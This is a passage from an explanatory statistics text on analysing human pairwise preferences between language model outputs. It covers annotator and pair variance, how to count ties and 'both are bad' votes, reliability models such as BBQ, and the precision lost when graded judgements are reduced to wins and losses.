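*Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026) tested whether people prefer short stories from language models trained to reason at length before they answer. The researchers compared DeepSeek-R1 with DeepSeek-V3, which lacks this training, and GPT-5 with GPT-4o. They ran the GPT comparison twice, once with GPT-5 adjusting how long it reasoned and once with its reasoning effort set to high. All three comparisons used the same 20 prompts, giving 60 pairs of roughly 500-word stories.

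Seven undergraduates in English and psychology, chosen from 70 applicants at one university, read all 60 pairs without knowing which language model wrote each story. For each pair they answered six questions: which story was more authentic, emotionally provoking, empathetic, engaging and complex, and which they preferred overall. They had to choose a story every time, so a reader with no preference still produced a win for one side. All seven saw the two stories in each pair in the same order, so any position bias is part of the pair effect.

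The researchers fitted the equation above separately to each question in each comparison, 18 fits in all, with 140 judgements in each. These are the results for overall preference:

| Comparison | Wins for the first | 95% mixed-effects interval | Pair variance | Annotator variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (automatic) v. GPT-4o | 60.0% | 43.4% to 77.5% | 0.00 | 0.49 |
| GPT-5 (high) v. GPT-4o | 62.9% | 45.7% to 80.8% | 0.00 | 0.58 |
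| DeepSeek-R1 v. DeepSeek-V3 | 42.9% | 27.4% to 57.5% | 0.30 | 0.22 |

For the first row, the mixed-effects interval includes 50%, so it doesn't establish that people prefer GPT-5's stories. A Wilson interval that treats the 140 judgements as independent would support that conclusion, because it is less than half as wide and runs from 51.7% to 67.7%. An annotator variance of 0.49 means that annotators one standard deviation below and above the typical one would choose GPT-5 about 44% and 76% of the time. Across all 60 pairs, one annotator preferred the reasoning-trained model 36.7% of the time and another preferred it 80% of the time.

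The 60.0% in the table is the observed win rate, but the interval comes from the intercept and so describes a typical reader. Correcting for this would make little difference, because with the variances in the first row, an average win rate of 60% corresponds to about 61% for a typical reader.

Both GPT-5 fits in the table are singular, with an estimated pair variance of zero, and so are four of the other 16 fits. An estimate of zero doesn't mean the pairs didn't differ, since the same 20 pairs in the first row had a variance of 0.38 on the empathy question. The annotator variance was larger than the pair variance in 12 of the 18 fits. Over all 18, the median annotator variance was 0.38 and the median pair variance was 0.28.

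Five of the 18 intervals excluded 50%, all in favour of the language model trained to reason. The clearest results were on emotion and empathy. In the first comparison, for example, readers chose GPT-5's stories over GPT-4o's as more emotionally provoking 70.7% of the time (58.4% to 83.3%). The researchers did not adjust for the number of intervals, and about one of the 18 would exclude 50% by chance if there were no real preferences.

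As a check, they also ran two cluster bootstraps with 10,000 resamples each. Resampling annotators gave five intervals that excluded 50%, as many as the mixed-effects fits did, and resampling pairs gave ten. In the pair bootstrap, GPT-5 had an overall win rate above 50% in at least 99.9% of resamples at both settings. Every one of those resamples contained the same seven annotators, so this figure doesn't reflect how much the result might change with different annotators.

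The study was too small to settle the overall question. The researchers calculated that a true difference from 50% would have to be at least 13 percentage points in one comparison, or 7 points across all 420 overall judgements, to have an 80% chance of producing a significant result. A difference between two comparisons would have to be at least 18 points. The 2.9-point gap between the two GPT-5 settings is far smaller. Even these thresholds are too low, because they allow for clustering by pair but not by annotator. The interval in the first row extends about 17 points either side of its centre, which implies that a single comparison could reliably detect only differences of roughly 24 points or more.

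### Are the annotators a sample?

Sometimes the analyst only needs to know what the annotators in the study prefer. A publisher with seven editors, for example, might want to know which language model those editors prefer. The analyst can then cluster by pair alone, or give each editor a fixed coefficient instead of a random effect.

Most studies use their annotators to draw conclusions about other people, so the annotators are a sample and the interval should account for differences between them. But a random effect only describes the population that the annotators could plausibly have come from. In the short-story study, that population is something like literature and psychology students who volunteer to judge stories, so an interval based on those seven annotators can't be generalized to readers as a whole.

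The same choice arises for groups of annotators. *PLURAL* (2026), a project on aligning language models with the values of different countries, had people in India, Brazil and Japan compare its language model with an ordinary version. It used random effects for participant, question and country, and estimated an overall win rate of 66% (z = 4.26). The win rate was 72% in India, 58% in Brazil and 71% in Japan.

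Three countries are too few to estimate how much countries vary. If they were a random sample of countries, a simple t-test on their three log-odds would give a p-value of about 0.07, much weaker evidence than a z of 4.26 suggests. But they weren't a random sample. The researchers dropped Malaysia and Zimbabwe because they couldn't recruit enough people there. It makes more sense to treat the three countries as fixed effects and report each one, which *PLURAL* also did with a second fit.

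It also makes sense to treat experts and crowdworkers as fixed groups, because they aren't a random sample of annotator types. *Whose Gold?* (2026) had two crowdworkers and two experts judge each of 10,461 comparisons of six language models. The groups often disagreed about particular responses but ranked the models identically. The experts disagreed with each other on 50.1% of comparisons, so much of the variation was within groups.

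### Random slopes and a study of citations

Annotators may also differ in how they react to some feature of a response, such as its length. A random slope allows for this:

$$\log\frac{p_{ij}}{1-p_{ij}} = \beta_0 + u_i + v_j + (\gamma + g_i)\,d_{ij}$$

Here d_ij is the difference in length, γ is the average effect of length, and g_i is annotator i's deviation from that average. If annotators differ in their taste for long answers, a hundred judgements from one person give much more information about that person's γ + g_i than about γ. Leaving out the random slope g_i would usually make the interval for γ too narrow. Dubois and colleagues use a slope of this kind in a simulated example to show that an automated judge favours long answers more than a human does.

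With more than two language models, a single effect per annotator is not enough, because an annotator can like A more than most people do and B less. *Human-Likeness and Conversational Preference Diverge for Synthesized Agent Speech in Customer-Service Calls* (2026) therefore adds random effects to a Bradley–Terry model. Each listener has a separate deviation from the average score for each speech system, plus a personal bias towards the first or second clip.

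Hou, Daumé and colleagues (2026) used random slopes on a much larger scale in *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data*, which studies how citations affect people's preferences between answers to scientific questions. Their main data came from SciArena, a site where researchers compare such answers. After removing ties and cases where both answers were bad, they had 12,249 comparisons covering 23 language models and 480 pairings of them.

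The regression predicts whether the first answer wins from five differences between the two answers: the variety of sources cited, the number of citations, the age of the sources, the length, and the share of content that the other answer lacks. It replaces each language model's Bradley–Terry score with two random intercepts, one for when the model wrote the first answer and one for when it wrote the second. Further random intercepts let each language model's performance vary with the type of question and the field.

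The slopes for the five differences could vary between pairings of language models, between 25 subjects, and between six types of question, but most datasets can't support nearly that much flexibility. Hou and colleagues started with the largest model they considered feasible and removed random effects until the fit was no longer singular. They then simplified the model further using the Akaike information criterion (AIC), which balances goodness of fit against the number of parameters. In their final model of human votes, the effect of the number of citations varies between subjects but not between pairings.

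The effects are in percentage points, which are easier to understand than log-odds, and are averaged over the random effects. Each row shows how the first answer's chance of winning changes when the difference in that feature rises by one standard deviation.

| Feature | Change in win rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Variety of sources | +1.8 points | 0.1 to 3.5 |
| Number of citations | −3.5 points | −5.3 to −1.8 |
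| Age of sources | +0.7 points | −0.3 to 1.7 |
| Length | −1.2 points | −3.4 to 1.0 |
| Content the other answer lacks | +4.2 points | 1.0 to 7.4 |

People seem to prefer answers that cite a wider range of sources but contain fewer citations overall. Hou and colleagues found the same pattern in ResearchQA, a smaller dataset with 169 usable comparisons between two language models. Length had a very different effect there, at +21.4 points. These are correlations, so they don't show that adding sources to an answer would win it more votes.

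The regression has no annotator effect, even though the SciArena votes came from only 102 researchers, who made about 120 comparisons each on average. If those researchers differ in how much they value citations, the intervals are too narrow. The result for the number of citations would probably hold with a somewhat wider interval, but the result for variety of sources might not, since its interval starts at only 0.06 points. The intervals also don't account for the search through different random effects, because they were calculated as if the final version had been chosen in advance.

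As a check, Hou and colleagues ranked the language models by their random intercepts and compared the ranking with SciArena's Elo ranking. The rank correlation of 0.92 is reassuring about the fit, but it isn't independent evidence that either ranking is right, because both come largely from the same votes.

### Reliability parameters

Another kind of statistical model gives each annotator a reliability parameter instead of a taste. Aczel, Theis and Wattenhofer (2026), in *Efficient Bayesian Inference from Noisy Pairwise Comparisons*, call their version BBQ. Annotator r judges according to the Bradley–Terry model with probability q_r and otherwise tosses a coin:

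$$P(r \text{ prefers } A) = q_r\,\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\beta_A-\beta_B)}} + (1-q_r)\,\frac{1}{2}$$

Software fits this model by repeating two steps until the scores stop changing noticeably. The first step calculates the probability that each judgement was real and not a coin toss. Suppose the current scores give A an 80% chance of beating B, and the annotator's q_r is 0.5. If the annotator chose A, the probability that the judgement was real is 0.4/0.65, or 62%. If the annotator chose B, it is 0.1/0.35, or 29%. The second step uses these probabilities as weights to update the scores and each annotator's q_r. In BBQ, a prior with a mean of 0.83 keeps annotators with few judgements from getting extreme values of q_r.

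*Aggregate-then-Calibrate for Human-centered Assessment with Theoretical Guarantees* (2026) describes an alternative to BBQ that multiplies the difference between two scores by the annotator's precision. The two approaches differ most when one response is obviously better. A precision of 0.5 turns a 60% win rate into 55% and a 99% win rate into 91%, so even an imprecise annotator gets most easy cases right. Under BBQ, an annotator with a q of 0.5 never picks the better response more than 75% of the time. BBQ therefore better describes annotators who click without reading, while the precision model better describes those who read but find close cases hard.

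Aczel and colleagues tested BBQ by resampling annotators and counting how often each method's top item matched that of a reference ranking. They compared it with a Bayesian Bradley–Terry model without a reliability parameter and with Crowd-BT, an earlier method that has one. The last two rows below are for image compression.

| Data | Comparisons | Annotators | No reliability parameter | Crowd-BT | BBQ |
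|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HUMAINE (language models) | 105,220 | 1,977 | 97.4% | 82.7% | 98.5% |
| MT-Bench (language models) | 3,355 | 65 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Images, screened annotators | 2,012 | 50 | 98.9% | 97.2% | 99.9% |
| Images, unscreened annotators | 2,062 | 62 | 23.6% | 32.4% | 61.4% |

BBQ made a large difference only when unscreened annotators judged images. The two language model datasets had little or no room for improvement, and on HUMAINE the agreement between the full rankings barely changed. Aczel and Theis worked for Mabyduck, a company that sells this kind of evaluation and funded the image study.

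Their other checks are less informative than they look. BBQ's estimate of an annotator's quality correlated with that annotator's agreement with the final ranking (r = 0.72 for the unscreened group), but BBQ uses that agreement to estimate quality. They also simulated pairs of equally good items, and BBQ's 99% intervals found a false difference slightly less than 1% of the time. The simulated judgements were independent coin tosses, so this test doesn't show whether the intervals would be wide enough if annotators differed in their tastes.

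### Carelessness or a different taste?

BBQ can't distinguish a careless annotator from a careful one with unusual preferences. If most people like long answers and one annotator consistently chooses short ones, that annotator will often disagree with the consensus and get a low q. The scores then give less weight to a real preference and no longer estimate the population average. A mixed-effects logistic model would instead give this annotator a large annotator effect or an unusual slope for length.

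Some researchers limit how much the model can adjust for each annotator. *Moving Beyond Medical Exams* (2025), which collected clinicians' preferences among answers to questions about mental healthcare, gave each annotator an offset and a slope in a Bradley–Terry model. It kept every slope between 0.5 and 2 to remove some noise while preserving most of the differences between experts.

Repeating some comparisons gives more direct evidence, because a careless annotator will often contradict an earlier answer, while one with unusual taste will mostly repeat it. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) similarly treats inconsistency as a sign that an annotator's recorded preferences may not be valid. Even careful annotators change their minds about close pairs, so the repeated comparisons should include some where the difference is clear.

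Without repeats, it is usually hard to tell differences in taste from random choices. In the short-story study, two annotators preferred the same story overall only 51.9% of the time, hardly more than chance. The researchers argue that this reflects real differences in taste. They cite the three pairs out of 60 on which all seven annotators agreed, but this is weak evidence because coin tosses would produce about one such pair. They also found that most annotators' overall choices matched their answers to at least one of the other five questions fairly well. That makes purely random clicking unlikely, but someone who picked a story hastily might well have favoured it on the other questions too. The annotators spent a median of 5.2 minutes on each pair, which is better evidence that they read the stories.

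The study of synthetic speech instead tested whether the differences between the systems' scores all grew or shrank by the same factor from one question to another. They should do so if listeners were merely more consistent when answering one of the questions. If the pattern of differences changed, that would mean listeners were judging something else. The same test could compare two groups of annotators of language model outputs, provided that each group supplied enough judgements to estimate its own scores.

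If the main worry is careless annotators, it is better to screen them with tasks that don't depend on their preferences. In the image study, screening consisted of eyesight and display-quality tests and some training comparisons. The screened and unscreened groups gave almost the same number of judgements. BBQ raised the share of resamples with the right winner from 23.6% to 61.4% in the unscreened group, while the ordinary Bayesian Bradley–Terry model, which has no reliability parameter, reached 98.9% in the screened group.

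## How should ties be counted?

Analysts usually either drop ties or count each one as half a win, and the choice can move a win rate by several percentage points. Suppose annotators compare language models A and B 200 times and record 60 wins for A, 40 losses and 100 ties. Dropping the ties gives A a win rate of 60% (60 of 100), and counting each tie as half a win gives 55% (110 of 200). Both figures are valid. The 60% is A's share of the decisive judgements, and the 55% estimates the win rate W from the first section, which averages over all judgements.

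If there had been 9,900 ties instead of 100, A would still have won 60% of the decisive judgements, but its win rate with ties counted as half-wins would be 50.1%. Someone choosing between A and B could then safely pick the cheaper one, but couldn't tell this from the 60% alone. The two conventions can also rank language models differently. If C beats B in 112 of 200 judgements and loses the other 88, its win rate is 56% under both conventions. With the original 100 ties, A's win rate is 55% if ties count as half-wins and 60% if they are excluded, so C ranks above A in the first case and below A in the second. Evaluators who publish the numbers of wins, losses and ties let readers calculate either figure.

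### The variance of half-wins

With half-wins, each judgement z is 1, 0.5 or 0. Let T be the probability of a tie. A tie adds 0.5 to the average of z but only 0.25 to the average of z², so the average of z² is W − T/4. Subtracting W² gives the variance:

$$\mathrm{Var}(z) = W(1-W) - \frac{T}{4}$$

In the example, the variance is 0.2475 − 0.125 = 0.1225. The standard error is √(0.1225/200), or 2.5 percentage points, and the 95% interval runs from 50.1% to 59.9%. The binomial formula leaves out the T/4, so it gives a standard error of 3.5 points and an interval from 48.1% to 61.9%, which makes the data wrongly appear compatible with a win rate of 50%.

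The wider interval would be right if the analyst had settled each tie by tossing a coin. *Statistical Models for the Analysis of Optimization Algorithms with Benchmark Functions* (2020) mentions this as one way to handle ties in a Bradley–Terry model. On average it also gives A 55%, but the coin tosses add T/4 to the variance of each judgement. Here that doubles the variance, which reduces precision as much as discarding half the judgements would.

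### Which language model is better?

Dropping the ties costs almost nothing if the only question is whether people prefer A to B. The interval for the decisive judgements alone, 50.4% to 69.6%, is twice as wide as the one for half-wins, but its centre is also twice as far from 50%. In fact, the usual normal-approximation test gives the same answer for both. With w wins, l losses and n judgements in total, the half-win rate exceeds 50% by (w − l)/2n. If A and B were equally good, its standard error would be √(w + l)/2n. Dividing one by the other gives

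$$\frac{w-l}{\sqrt{w+l}} = \frac{20}{10} = 2.0$$

The total n cancels, so the number of ties does not affect the strength of the evidence. The evidence is as borderline under either convention as for 60 wins out of 100 with no ties.

When two language models are close, counting ties can't show which is ahead, because a small lead for A produces practically the same number of ties as an equally small lead for B. In Huang and colleagues' arena, 159 of 1,291 valid votes were ties and 129 were "both are bad". Dropping both kinds removes 22% of the votes but very little evidence about which of two similar models people prefer.

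Ties contain information about the size of a large gap between two language models, because a much better model should tie less often. To use that information, or to predict how often people will see no difference, an analyst needs a statistical model that treats a tie as a separate outcome.

### The Rao–Kupper and Davidson models

*Interpretable Feature Discovery from Unstructured Data Using LLMs and Statistical Choice Models* (2026) traces such models back to 1960, when Glenn and David added a threshold to Thurstone's model with normally distributed noise. Rao and Kupper did the same for the logistic version in 1967. An annotator perceives some difference in quality between two responses, and names a winner only if the difference is larger than a threshold η. Writing δ for A's score minus B's,

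$$P(A \text{ wins}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\delta-\eta)}}, \qquad P(B \text{ wins}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{\delta+\eta}}$$

and the remaining probability goes to a tie. If η is zero, this is the Bradley–Terry model. For the example, the best-fitting values are δ = 0.27 and η = 1.12. A's probability of winning is then 1/(1 + e^0.85), or 30%, and B's is 1/(1 + e^1.39), or 20%, which leaves 50% for ties. The same idea extends to graded answers, with more thresholds.

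Davidson's model, from 1970, has a tie parameter ν in place of a threshold:

$$P(A \text{ wins}) = \frac{e^{\delta/2}}{e^{\delta/2}+e^{-\delta/2}+\nu}, \qquad P(\text{tie}) = \frac{\nu}{e^{\delta/2}+e^{-\delta/2}+\nu}$$

Here the best fit is δ = 0.405 and ν = 2.04, and the probability of a tie is 2.04/(1.22 + 0.82 + 2.04), or 50%. One can think of the model as first determining whether there is a winner, then picking the winner with the ordinary Bradley–Terry formula.

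The two models give A different leads, 0.27 and 0.405, from the same data. *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (2024) explains why. Davidson started from Luce's choice axiom, which requires the ratio of wins to losses to depend only on the two scores. A's 60 wins and 40 losses have a log ratio of 0.405, which equals Davidson's δ. Rao and Kupper's model violates the axiom because its ratio also depends on the threshold. Scores from the two models are therefore not comparable, and only Davidson's have the same meaning as Bradley–Terry scores fitted without ties.

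The Rao–Kupper and Davidson models make similar predictions unless one language model is much stronger than the other. Suppose η and ν stay the same and A improves until it wins 90% of the decisive judgements. The Rao–Kupper model then predicts ties in 33% of all judgements, and the Davidson model predicts them in 38%. The Davidson model seems the better default for leaderboards, mainly because its scores are easier to interpret.

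In both models, a single parameter sets the tie rate for every evenly matched pair. This assumption is doubtful for language models, since two that write nearly identical answers should tie more often than two equally popular ones with very different styles. The analyst can give each pair its own threshold, but fifty language models would need 1,225 of them. A factored version builds the thresholds from a few numbers per language model. In its simplest form, each language model has one number and a pair's threshold is the sum of the two, so fifty language models need only 50 parameters. This should improve predictions of ties considerably, but it is less likely to change which language model ranks first, since decisive votes provide most of the evidence for that.

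### Half-wins in a Bradley–Terry fit

Most leaderboards don't use a tie model. When LMArena released its ranking software, the package contained only the Bradley–Terry model and an extension for features such as style. The usual workaround is to let each tie add half the log-probability of a win for A and half that of a win for B. The fitted scores then reproduce each language model's wins plus half its ties. (A full Davidson fit also matches this total, but it accounts for the ties separately.)

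Half-wins shrink the gaps between scores. In the example, the gap between A and B is 70 Elo points without ties and 35 with half-wins. On Chatbot Arena, ties and "both are bad" votes together made up about 36% of votes up to August 2024. At that rate, a 100-point gap among decisive votes would become about 63 points. Converting half-win ratings back into percentages can also mislead, because the resulting win rate includes half-wins. A 100-point lead implies a win rate of 64%, but if 36% of votes are undecided, voters choose the leader 46% of the time and its opponent 18% of the time.

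If every pair had a similar tie rate, counting ties as half-wins would shrink all the gaps by a similar proportion and leave the ranking the same. This appears to be roughly true on Arena. Chen and colleagues calculated ratings for Arena's language models twice, once with ties as half-wins and once from decisive votes only, and the two sets of ratings had a correlation of .999.

When ties count as half-wins, the default standard errors from a plain Bradley–Terry fit repeat the binomial mistake. With only A and B, they again give the interval from 48.1% to 61.9%. For two closely matched language models on Arena, they would be about 25% too large if every undecided vote counted as half a win. Counting ties this way also doesn't model the probability of a tie, so Fradkin and colleagues, who use this method, call their objective a pseudo-likelihood and their standard errors approximate.

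A sandwich standard error avoids this because it uses the actual distances between the judgements and the fitted win rate, and so stays valid in large samples even when the statistical model is not exactly true. In the example, the wins are 0.45 away from 55%, the losses 0.55 and the ties 0.05:

$$\frac{\sqrt{60 \times 0.45^2 + 40 \times 0.55^2 + 100 \times 0.05^2}}{200} = 0.025$$

The correct figure is 2.5 points. Resampling the judgements also works. Another easy mistake is to enter each tie as one win and one loss while entering each decisive judgement once. This gives ties double weight and lowers A's win rate to 53.3%.

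### Should a draw pull two ratings together?

In chess, a draw is evidence that the players are about equally strong, so the Elo update takes points from the higher-rated player and gives them to the lower-rated one. In *Drawing Conclusions from Draws*, Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) doubt that this makes sense for language models. Two responses can be equally good because the question was easy, even if one model is much better overall.

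They tested four rating systems that update after every vote: Elo, Glicko-2, an online version of Bradley–Terry, and TrueSkill. The data were 106,000 text battles, 24,000 between systems that search the web, and 30,000 about images. Draws made up 30–40% of each dataset. The researchers went through the votes in order and predicted each result before updating the ratings, predicting a draw whenever the two models' expected win rates were close enough. They then repeated this without updating the ratings after draws, but still predicted every result, including draws.

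Averaged over the datasets, ignoring draws raised prediction accuracy by a relative 3.0% for Elo, 1.1% for Bradley–Terry, 0.7% for Glicko-2 and 0.5% for TrueSkill. On the image votes, for example, Bradley–Terry's accuracy rose from 46.96% to 47.46%. Skipping the same number of updates at random had almost no effect, so the gains did not come simply from making fewer updates.

Tang and colleagues also had GPT-4.1 rate the difficulty and subjectivity of 3,000 prompts from 0 to 5. Draws were 1.37 times as likely for prompts rated 0 for difficulty, and 1.35 times as likely for those rated 0 for subjectivity. The gap between the two models' ratings mattered much less. In the tenth of battles with the largest gaps, draws occurred at 0.89 to 0.96 times the usual rate.

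The results support the view that a tie mostly reflects the prompt. They are weaker evidence against tie models, which also predict that differences in rating have little effect on how often ties occur. If evenly matched language models tie 36% of the time, the Davidson model predicts ties 35% of the time at a gap of 100 Elo points and 32% at 200.

The case for ignoring draws is also weaker for leaderboards that fit all their votes at once. Updating after each vote makes ratings noisy, and an uninformative draw can add to the noise. In the Bradley–Terry version that Tang and colleagues describe, a draw triggers both a win update and a loss update, which gives it twice the weight of a half-win. The .999 correlation that Chen and colleagues found suggests that the choice matters much less in a single fit. The analyst can then choose between counting draws as half-wins and using only decisive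 votes, based on which win rate readers need.

### Is "both are bad" a tie?

Arena's early rating code treated a "both are bad" vote as a tie. In *Human level representation?*, a discussion thread about that code, users noticed that the "tie" and "both are bad" buttons had the same effect and asked why. Chen and colleagues also counted both as half-wins in their main ratings. Draws were common enough in Tang and colleagues' study that they probably include both kinds, which would mix easy prompts that both models handled well with hard ones that both failed.

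Some evidence suggests that ties and "both are bad" votes mean different things. Chen and colleagues found that the share of "both are bad" votes rose on unchanged pairs between January and August 2024, while the share of decisive votes fell by 1.96 percentage points a month and the share of ties barely changed. Many of the people who rejected both responses would presumably have named a winner a few months earlier. A voter who chooses "both are bad" may therefore still prefer one response, unlike a voter who declares a tie.

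This makes half-wins a poor way to count "both are bad" votes when comparing ratings over time. The stronger language model won about 66.5% of decisive votes throughout those months. But its win rate with half-wins would have dropped by roughly 2.4 points as decisive votes became rarer, and the two models would have seemed to converge even though neither had changed.

Counting a "both are bad" vote as a loss for both sides, as Stanford AIMS Lab does, causes a different problem, because the scores then mix how often people prefer A with how often they find either response acceptable. If 50 of the 100 ties in the example were really "both are bad" votes, A would score 42.5% and B 32.5%. These scores add up to 75%, but win rates in a Bradley–Terry model must add up to 100%.

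Excluding "both are bad" votes gives a cleaner comparison but loses information about the hardest prompts, where the choice of language model may matter most. It also removes more data from some pairs than from others. In Chen and colleagues' data, these votes made up 20.4% of the total on the weakest third of pairs and 14.5% on the strongest third. The remaining votes would also look the same if both language models got worse by the same amount.

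Fradkin and colleagues keep this information by treating rejection as a third option with a value of its own:

$$P(\text{reject both}) = \frac{e^{V_0}}{e^{V_0}+e^{V_A}+e^{V_B}}$$

V_A and V_B are the values the voter places on the two responses, and V_0 is the value of rejecting both. If these are 1.0, 0.6 and 0, the voter rejects both responses 18% of the time. If both responses improve by 0.5, this falls to 12%, while the odds of choosing A over B stay the same. A user in the discussion thread similarly suggested counting "both are bad" as a loss to a hypothetical perfect AI. Either method gives the scores a meaningful zero point, which ordinary Bradley–Terry scores lack, but the zero moves as voters become harder to please.

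Some platforms prefer not to offer a "both bad" button. In *Add "both bad" option*, ChuckMcSneed asked for one on Judge Arena, a site where people compare automated judges. Its operator, Atla, replied that A, B and tie already cover every case, and that adding "both bad" would invite "both good" and "both mediocre". A, B and tie do cover every preference, but they don't record whether either response is acceptable. Chen and colleagues suggest asking voters on every comparison which response is better, with no tie allowed, and whether each is acceptable. This takes voters longer, but those who dislike both responses can still say which is worse.

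## What is lost when graded judgements are reduced to wins and losses?

Recording "much better" and "slightly better" as plain wins loses about as much precision as throwing away 10% to 20% of the judgements. It can also change which language model looks better, because a model that usually wins by a little may lose by a lot the rest of the time. When several annotators judge the same pair and the analyst keeps only the majority's choice, the analyst can no longer tell how much they disagreed. But turning the grades into numbers and averaging them isn't safe, because people use the words "much better" differently.

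### The ordered logit model

Suppose annotators choose between four answers: A much better, A slightly better, B slightly better and B much better. The ordered logit model assumes that an annotator perceives a difference in quality, which equals A's score minus B's (δ) plus logistic noise. Thresholds at −τ, 0 and τ divide this hidden scale into the four answers, so that

$$P(A \text{ much better}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\delta-\tau)}}, \qquad P(A \text{ wins}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\delta}}, \qquad P(B \text{ much better}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{\delta+\tau}}$$

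Subtraction gives the probabilities of the two "slightly better" answers. If δ is 0.4 and τ is 1.1, annotators answer "A much better" 33% of the time, "A slightly better" 27%, "B slightly better" 22% and "B much better" 18%. The middle formula is the Bradley–Terry model, so δ has the same meaning as before.

The thresholds are symmetric because "much better" should mean the same whichever response it describes. If the scale includes a tie, two thresholds close to zero replace the one at zero. With only three answers, this is the Rao–Kupper model. *Models for Paired Comparison Data* (2012) also describes an alternative that models the odds between neighbouring answers and becomes Davidson's model when there are three answers. *Statistical inference for pairwise comparison models* (2024) proves that the estimated scores are approximately normal in large samples, including for a version with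 four answers, so the usual standard errors apply.

The statistical model predicts that the log-odds of A winning equal half the gap between the log-odds of "A much better" and the log-odds of "B much better". In the example, the two log-odds are −0.7 and −1.5, so half the gap is 0.4, which matches the log-odds of A winning. If the two quantities are very different in real data, a single δ can't describe both how often A wins and how strongly.

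### How much precision is lost?

Fisher information measures how precisely each judgement determines δ. With n independent judgements and information I per judgement, the standard error of δ is about 1/√(nI). If p_k is the share of judgements that give answer k, then

$$I = \sum_k \frac{1}{p_k}\left(\frac{dp_k}{d\delta}\right)^2$$

Number the answers upwards from "B much better" and let G_k be the share at or below answer k. Each G_k is a logistic function of τ_k − δ, where τ_k is the threshold above answer k. The slope of a logistic function F is F(1−F), so G_k changes with δ at the rate −G_k(1−G_k). Since p_k is G_k − G_{k−1}, subtracting neighbouring rates gives

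$$\frac{dp_k}{d\delta} = p_k\,(G_k + G_{k-1} - 1)$$

and therefore

$$I = \sum_k p_k\,(G_k + G_{k-1} - 1)^2 = \frac{1 - \sum_k p_k^3}{3}$$

The last step uses the identity p_k(G_k + G_{k−1})² = [4(G_k³ − G_{k−1}³) − p_k³]/3. In the sum over k, the cubes of G cancel except at the two ends of the scale.

If annotators could report their exact position on the hidden scale, every share would be tiny, Σp³ would fall to zero and I would be 1/3. So 1 − Σp³ is the fraction of the available information that a set of answers keeps. Two equally common answers keep 75% of it, four keep 94% and seven keep 98%. These percentages assume that the thresholds are known, but for closely matched language models, estimating them makes no difference in large samples.

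The table shows what happens when an analyst merges the strengths but keeps any ties.

| Shares of the answers | Information kept | After merging strengths | Extra judgements needed to compensate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four answers, 25% each | 94% | 75% | 25% |
| Four answers: 5%, 45%, 45%, 5% | 82% | 75% | 9% |
| Five answers: 15%, 25%, 20% (tie), 25%, 15% | 95% | 86% | 10% |
| Seven answers including a tie, 14.3% each | 98% | 84% | 17% |

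With 200 judgements spread evenly over four response options, the margin of error on a win rate near 50% would be 6.2 percentage points if the analysis uses the strength of each preference and 6.9 if it uses only wins and losses. The gain is smaller when annotators rarely choose "much better", as in the second row. *The number of response categories in ordered response models* (2021) proves that a finer scale adds information under this kind of statistical model, but the formula shows little further gain beyond about four options.

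Medical researchers face the same choice when they decide whether to reduce an anxiety score to "case" or "not a case". *Sample sizes for cancer trials where Health Related Quality of Life is the primary outcome* warns that planning a trial around the reduced score can make it much larger than necessary. For language models, using grades usually reduces the required sample size by less than the table suggests, because grades reduce only the noise in individual judgements. If most of the uncertainty comes from having only seven annotators, recording the strength of their preferences will barely narrow the interval.

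### Winning often and losing badly

Suppose A is slightly better than B in 60% of judgements and much worse in the other 40%. A's win rate is 60%, but if a slight win counts as +1 and a heavy loss as −3, its average score is 0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6, which puts B ahead. B stays ahead as long as a heavy loss counts for more than 1.5 slight wins.

The difference between "slightly better" and "much better" can be important. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin et al., 2024) describes a dataset for which NVIDIA gave annotators written definitions of these grades. Annotators were to choose "slightly better" only if both responses were equally correct and followed the instructions equally well, and "much better" if one was correct and the other wasn't. Under those rules, A might win 60% of comparisons on clarity and formatting and lose the other 40% because its answers were wrong. Many users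 would prefer B even though A wins more often.

An ordered logit model with symmetric thresholds cannot produce this pattern. Under this model, if A wins more than half the time, δ is positive and "A much better" must be more common than "B much better". When fitted to these data, the model gives a δ of about −0.46 and predicts that A wins 39% of the time, but A won 60%. The check described above would reveal the problem. The calculation of lost precision assumes that the win rate and the strengths point in the same direction, so it does not apply to cases like this one.

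Ethayarajh and Jurafsky (2022) argue in *The Authenticity Gap in Human Evaluation* that people may prefer system Y to system X even if X wins more than half of the comparisons, because X sometimes fails catastrophically. They also argue that no formula for combining separate judgements is right for everyone, since one person might choose a system by how often it wins and another by its worst output. They propose showing annotators several outputs from each system and asking for the percentage chance that one system is better than the other, so that annotators decide for themselves how much a bad failure matters.

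Ethayarajh and Jurafsky tested this with 90 crowdworkers, who each saw five prompts and read stories by people and by four sizes of the language model GPT-3, all written for the same kind of prompt. The researchers expected each larger size to beat the next smaller one, people to beat the smallest, and no difference between people and the largest. The percentage estimates matched all five expectations, while ordinary 1-to-5 ratings of the same stories matched only two.

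The result is encouraging, but the fifth expectation was that there would be no difference, which a non-significant result doesn't prove. The paper attributes the failures to distorted ratings rather than a shortage of data, because it calculated that every test had almost 100% power. That is hard to reconcile with the non-significant ratings, since the calculation used the observed effects, and a test that fails to detect an effect of a given size can't have had high power to detect one of that size. The experiment compared the paper's method with ratings of single stories, so it doesn't show that the method is better than graded comparisons. The percentages also measure confidence that one system is better, not how much better it is.

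Levtsov and Ustalov (2025), in *Confidence and Stability of Global and Pairwise Scores in NLP Evaluation*, show how little a rare failure affects a ranking based on wins. They added long random strings to 5% of the outputs of text-generation systems and compared the outputs automatically with correct answers. The damaged systems fell to near the bottom on two measures of average error, but the Bradley–Terry ranking, which used only which output was closer to the correct answer, stayed largely the same. One would expect this, because if a language model wins 60% of comparisons and 5% of its responses become unreadable, its win rate falls only to 57%, however bad those responses are.

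Levtsov and Ustalov see some merit in this, because a promising system with a rare and perhaps fixable fault keeps a high rank. One of their average measures, which scores overlapping strings of characters, was also stable, so averages don't always reveal rare failures. They recommend using more than one measure or filtering out the extreme cases first. For human judgements, the simplest precaution is to publish the share of "much worse" verdicts beside the win rate, which avoids having to decide how many slight wins offset a heavy loss. Harrell (2018), in *Information Gain From Using Ordinal Instead of Binary Outcomes*, notes that in medicine, too, separating severe events from milder ones helps most when a treatment has a larger effect on the severe ones.

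### What a second threshold reveals

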